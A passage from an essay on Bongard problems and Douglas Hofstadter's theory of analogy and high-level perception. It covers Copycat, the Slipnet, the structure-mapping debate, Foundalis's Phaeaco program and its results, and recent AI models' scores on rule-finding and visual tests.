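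New puzzles are a better safeguard. Matt Hodges made *BP1293*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems, by hand in August 2026 to test models that could not have seen it in training. He first came across the puzzles in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as he explains in *Bongard Problems*. In each picture, a line divides some dots into two groups. On the puzzle's left side, the sizes of the two groups are always neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, such as 5 and 8, while the right side includes near misses such as 2 and 5. Solving it would rule out a memorised answer, but would also depend on having learned some mathematics, much as BP 100 depends on having learned an alphabet.

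All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. In September 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6 at 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.95% on the three versions of ARC-AGI, a different test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Models have clearly become very good at finding unfamiliar rules. But in the first two versions a model can receive each grid as a table of numbers, so it doesn't have to identify the basic elements of the picture.

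Models' vision has lagged behind their ability to find rules. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual questions, including some about counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Yet Claude Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 97.5% and 90.0% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A model can therefore be excellent at finding rules and still be poor at interpreting pictures, and a Bongard problem requires both skills. If the newest models still fail some of Bongard's hundred problems, the reason may have more to do with vision than with anything Hofstadter would have called "pure" intelligence.

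## Analogy and high-level perception in Hofstadter's later work

Hofstadter spent much of his later career arguing that interpreting a thing and finding a rule for it both depend on seeing one thing as another, and so are not separate skills. The idea already appears in his discussion of BP 70 and BP 71 in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

### One problem in two disguises

BP 70 shows twigs and BP 71 shows objects inside objects, so the two look nothing alike. Hofstadter points out that both contrast one level of nesting with two, which makes them the same problem at a sufficiently abstract level. Noticing this shared conceptual skeleton means seeing an analogy between them.

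Noticing the analogy between BP 70 and BP 71 is a lot like solving a Bongard problem. "A twig on a twig" doesn't match "a shape in a shape", so the solver has to replace both descriptions with a more general one. The analogy also needs a slippage between left and right, because the deeper nesting is on the right in BP 70 and on the left in BP 71.

Hofstadter uses BP 70 and BP 71 to argue against the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who divided science into long periods of normal work within an accepted framework, or paradigm, and rare revolutions that replace it. Hofstadter says that paradigm shifts happen all the time in solving Bongard problems, and on every scale. Giving up on "pointy" in BP 33 and trying "acute" is a very small one. Seeing BP 70 and BP 71 as the same problem is a larger one, and working out what the whole collection is about, without any explanation, would be larger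 still. He thinks the same mechanisms of thought produce all of these shifts, and that real science also has shifts of every size.

This is a good argument against the idea that revolutions require a special kind of thinking, but a weaker one against Kuhn's account of scientific communities. A solver can drop a bad description of BP 33 in a second and lose nothing, but a scientific community has textbooks, instruments and careers tied to its framework. Large changes could therefore still be rare and disruptive even if the thinking behind them were ordinary.

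### The case against ready-made descriptions

By the early 1990s Hofstadter was calling this kind of seeing high-level perception, which means making sense of raw data at the level of concepts, whether or not the eyes are involved. His research group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, describes a range of examples that includes, in order, recognising a red apple on a table, recognising a mess in a friend's romantic relationship and, near the far end, grasping the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she had cured in others.

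Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle". David Chalmers and Robert French had both been Hofstadter's students. People can perceive the same data in different ways, depending on the context and their own state of mind, so they reject the idea that perception attaches one fixed representation to each situation. When someone makes an analogy, the context for perceiving one half includes the other, so the comparison helps to shape the descriptions being compared. Linhares's argument about Bongard problems is a special case of this argument.

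Chalmers and colleagues criticized programs that start from descriptions written by people. BACON, for example, rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from tables that held only the distances and periods the law relates. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) finds analogies between two sets of statements. To compare the solar system with an atom, it needs statements about what attracts what and what revolves around what. They object that whoever picked out those facts, from everything known about suns and atoms, had already done the hard part. Foundalis makes much the same complaint about RF4.

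The 1992 paper argues that no separate "representation module" could ever supply such programs with their descriptions, because what counts as a good description depends on how the rest of the mind is using it.

### Copycat and the Slipnet

Their example of a better design was Copycat, the program Hofstadter had proposed in 1984 and Melanie Mitchell then built as his doctoral student. It solves analogies between strings of letters. Suppose that abc changes to abd, and the question is what aabbcc should change to. A very literal answer is aabbcd, in which only the last letter has changed. Copycat can also reach aabbdd, in roughly these steps:

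1. Small pieces of code, called codelets, look for relations between letters. They find that each letter of abc is the successor of the one before, and that aabbcc contains pairs of identical letters.
2. Other codelets join each pair into a group, so that aabbcc becomes a run of three groups.
3. The program matches the letter c in abc with the group cc. To do this, it lets the concept "letter" slip to "group".
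4. It describes the original change as "replace the last letter with its successor". The slippage turns this into "replace the last group with its successor", which gives aabbdd.

These steps overlap in practice. Seeing aabbcc as three groups is more attractive because the groups match the three letters of abc. The comparison therefore affects the description, as it must under the 1992 argument.

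In the Slipnet, Copycat's concept network, each link has a weight that affects how easily one concept can replace another. Each concept also has a "conceptual depth", and deep concepts slip less readily than shallow ones. A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It starts high and falls as the program builds a coherent description. If the program reaches a dead end, the temperature can rise again, and codelets then take apart some of what they have built.

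Copycat implements what Hofstadter had called tentativity, since a dead end can lead it to abandon a description. But its designers still decide how close two concepts are, because they set the weights and depths by hand.

### The reply from structure mapping

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues defend their own program, SME. They accept that building descriptions and comparing them affect each other, but deny that this makes them a single process. Breathing and circulation also depend heavily on each other, yet biologists have learned a great deal by studying them as two systems.

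SME first lists possible matches between individual statements in the two descriptions. It then throws out inconsistent matches, such as those that pair one item with two others, and combines the rest into a few overall interpretations. It ranks interpretations that preserve a connected system of relations above those that preserve isolated facts. If a statement in the first description belongs to the shared system but has no counterpart in the second, SME generates the counterpart as a candidate inference.

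The main evidence from Forbus and colleagues is PHINEAS, a program that uses SME as a component. In one test, PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick is put into cold water. It had no concept of heat flow, so it searched its memory for similar behavior and found liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. SME matched the two cases, and PHINEAS proposed a new process in which temperature played the part of pressure. To work out what the heat could flow through, it extended the analogy using the background knowledge that an object in a liquid is in contact with that liquid. It then tested the result against the original observation.

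PHINEAS is a counterexample to the claim that a general-purpose matcher can't help a program build new descriptions. But it began with a description already stated in terms of temperature, so it didn't have to discover that temperature mattered. Discovering which features matter would be most of the task in a Bongard problem.

Forbus and colleagues also discuss a 1993 experiment by Medin and colleagues, in which people compared drawings of creatures with pronged hands. One drawing was ambiguous. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged creature said that both had four. This seems to support Hofstadter strongly, since people described the same drawing differently in different comparisons. Forbus and colleagues can also explain it, using separate processes that take turns. A first look records some bumps,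 a comparison suggests how many prongs to look for, and a second look settles the number. They add that nobody could see six prongs, so the flexibility has limits.

Their criticisms of Copycat are stronger. Copycat starts from typed letters, so its perception doesn't involve images. Its hand-set Slipnet looks like the kind of tailoring that Chalmers and colleagues had objected to in SME. It can't learn from an analogy or recall a past situation that resembles the present one. Mitchell's own account of the program also distinguishes the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

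"Even in principle" was therefore too strong. French later took a milder position in a review, *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002). It gives a widely accepted list of four processes: recognising a source for the analogy, working out the mapping, transferring information and learning from the result. It then adds the 1992 proposal that programs should also build their representations as they go and let the processes interact. This position is much easier to defend, and it keeps the point that matters most for the puzzles, that giving a program ready-made descriptions removes much of the problem.

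### Phaeaco

Foundalis's program Phaeaco, which he completed in 2006, used Copycat's general design but started from pictures. Its input was the twelve boxes of a Bongard problem, each a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with no lines or shapes identified in advance.

Foundalis had not yet turned his own diagrams of linked concepts into a program when he found much the same idea on page 652 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He recalls that the match was so close that he briefly thought "something mysterious was happening". The coincidence was less remarkable than it seemed to him, because AI researchers had been drawing concepts as networks since the 1960s.

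Phaeaco works on two levels. A "retinal" level finds lines, curves and other features in the pixels, and a "cognitive" level forms patterns and compares them. The cognitive level can adjust how the retinal level works, but Foundalis says most of the information flows from the retinal level to the cognitive one. Phaeaco, which Hofstadter's own group built specifically for Bongard problems, is therefore closer to the interacting parts that Forbus and colleagues describe than to a single inseparable process.

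The program first looks at all twelve boxes together and builds an overall pattern for each side. In BP 3 this is enough, because one pattern is outlined and the other filled. In BP 2 it compares the average size and spread of the figures on each side, identifies size as a possible rule, and then checks every box. If the overall patterns don't suggest a rule, it examines individual boxes more closely. It can also add shapes that aren't in the picture. For BP 4, it wraps a figure in something like an elastic band and looks for gaps between the band and the outline, which show that the figure is concave.

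Foundalis describes 14 of Bongard's hundred problems that the program could solve: BP 1 to BP 5, BP 8, BP 11, BP 15, BP 21 to BP 23, BP 39, BP 56 and BP 85. He calls the number relatively small, but argues that the number solved is a poor measure if people have to prepare the input. For some of the 14, he compared the program with the students in his experiment:

| Problem | Rule | Phaeaco's success rate | Students' success rate |
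|---|---|---|---|
| BP 1 | empty boxes against boxes with figures | 100% | 100% |
| BP 3 | outlined against filled | 98% | 100% |
| BP 85 | three lines against five | 94% | 90% |
| BP 4 | convex against concave | 20% | 16% |
| BP 21 | a small figure is present or absent | 34% | 65% |
| BP 56 | all figures in a box have the same texture, or not | 20% | 71% |

Phaeaco's behaviour is partly random, so its column gives the share of its attempts that succeeded, while the students' column gives the share of students who succeeded. Foundalis writes that the program did nearly as well as people on the problems it could solve, which is fair for the first four rows but not for the last two.

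Phaeaco's trouble with BP 56 was mostly in checking the answer. It often had the right rule but rejected it after misperceiving at least one of the twelve boxes. The vision-language models that Wüst and colleagues tested had almost the opposite fault. They could name rules that they failed to apply to the pictures.

The total understates two of the program's successes. Once Foundalis had made it able to solve BP 56, it also solved BP 22 and BP 39 without any new code. All three depend on whether the figures in a box share a value, whatever that value is, so the program was applying one abstract idea to three problems. On BP 21, it sometimes answered that all the figures on the right were about the same size. Foundalis first took this for a mistake, but it was true, and he had not noticed it himself.

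Phaeaco could also learn concepts, a process Hofstadter's sketch had left largely unexplained. It started without the concept of a triangle, and a user could teach it by drawing examples and typing phrases about them. A person still had to choose what to teach it. Foundalis wrote that the program could not, among other things, combine several features into one rule, ignore irrelevant detail or describe its own descriptions. The last two are the filtering and the descriptions of descriptions from chapter 19, which were among the techniques Hofstadter had thought most important.

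In January 2008 Foundalis announced that he had stopped working on Bongard problems because he had become frightened by ethical issues he saw in this line of research.

### The puzzles in Hofstadter's later writing

Foundalis's list of references on Bongard problems and related topics includes only three of Hofstadter's publications after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Foundalis directs readers to the pages on the Slipnet in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), the group's book about its programs.

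Foundalis describes "On Seeing A's and Seeing As", from the same year, as a review of Hofstadter's ideas about Bongard problems, pattern recognition and AI in general, and Letter Spirit, a project on designing alphabets in a consistent style. The title's pun connects recognising the letter A with seeing one thing as another. BP 100 requires both, because the solver has to see six quite different drawings as the same letter.

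The third item is *Le Ton beau de Marot* (1997), a book about translation built around a short French poem by Clément Marot. Foundalis lists only pages 84 to 86, and the book mainly continues the idea behind the puzzles. A reviewer in Philosophy Now thought that it and *Fluid Concepts* were both about what it means to be "the same thing". The reviewer modelled the review's opening paragraph on Marot's poem and asked whether the two could count as the same. A translator who changes every word of a poem but keeps its form and spirit raises the question Hofstadter had raised about BP 70 and BP 71.

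In *A Review of Mental Leaps*, about a book by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, Hofstadter (1995) writes that extracting the gist of a situation is the key to analogy and "to all intelligence". He discusses George Ball, an American official who compared the Vietnam War with an earlier war and correctly predicted disaster. Hofstadter suggests that this doesn't make Ball a great maker of analogies, because Ball may just have been lucky in which war came to mind.

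"Analogy as the Core of Cognition" (2001), which is not on Foundalis's list, extends the idea to memory, language and everyday life, and proposes that every concept is a bundle of analogies. The essay appeared in a collection co-edited by Gentner, one of Hofstadter's critics in 1998. *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), which he wrote with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander, develops the idea further. According to Indiana University Bloomington's description, people choose their words by analogy without noticing, and analogy frames how they understand even the most ordinary situations.

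The idea became harder to test as Hofstadter broadened it. With BP 70 and BP 71, he could say exactly what the two problems shared and what had to slip. If recognising an apple is also an analogy, it is hard to imagine any example of thinking that would count against the theory. Forbus and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 1998, calling high-level perception an attractive metaphor that was too vague to be a technical proposal.

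### Hofstadter on current AI

Hofstadter was for some years a prominent critic of large language models. He reversed his position in a podcast interview posted in June 2023, and *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* brought the interview to a wider audience. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic and said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

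Mitchell has been surprised too. In August 2026 she told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* that she would never have dreamed that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, makes a related point about another theme of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Like many readers, he had concluded from the book that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence, yet nobody had to build it into today's models. (He doesn't count the way a language model feeds on its own output, which he regards as mere feedback.)

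Nobody built a Slipnet into these models either. Their success is good evidence that programmers don't have to design mechanisms for slippage by hand, though training may have produced similar mechanisms. In 1992, Chalmers and colleagues correctly predicted that rigid, hand-coded representations would prove a dead end, and today's leading models learn their representations from data.

Hofstadter's more recent remarks don't settle whether he sees his view of analogy as confirmed or overturned. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, from June 2025, the science writer John Horgan (2025) asked him whether ChatGPT still scared him. Hofstadter said that it did, along with all of today's AI, and compared humanity to a driver who speeds up as the fog gets thicker. He did not mention analogy. He recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?",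 on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and he told Horgan he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.
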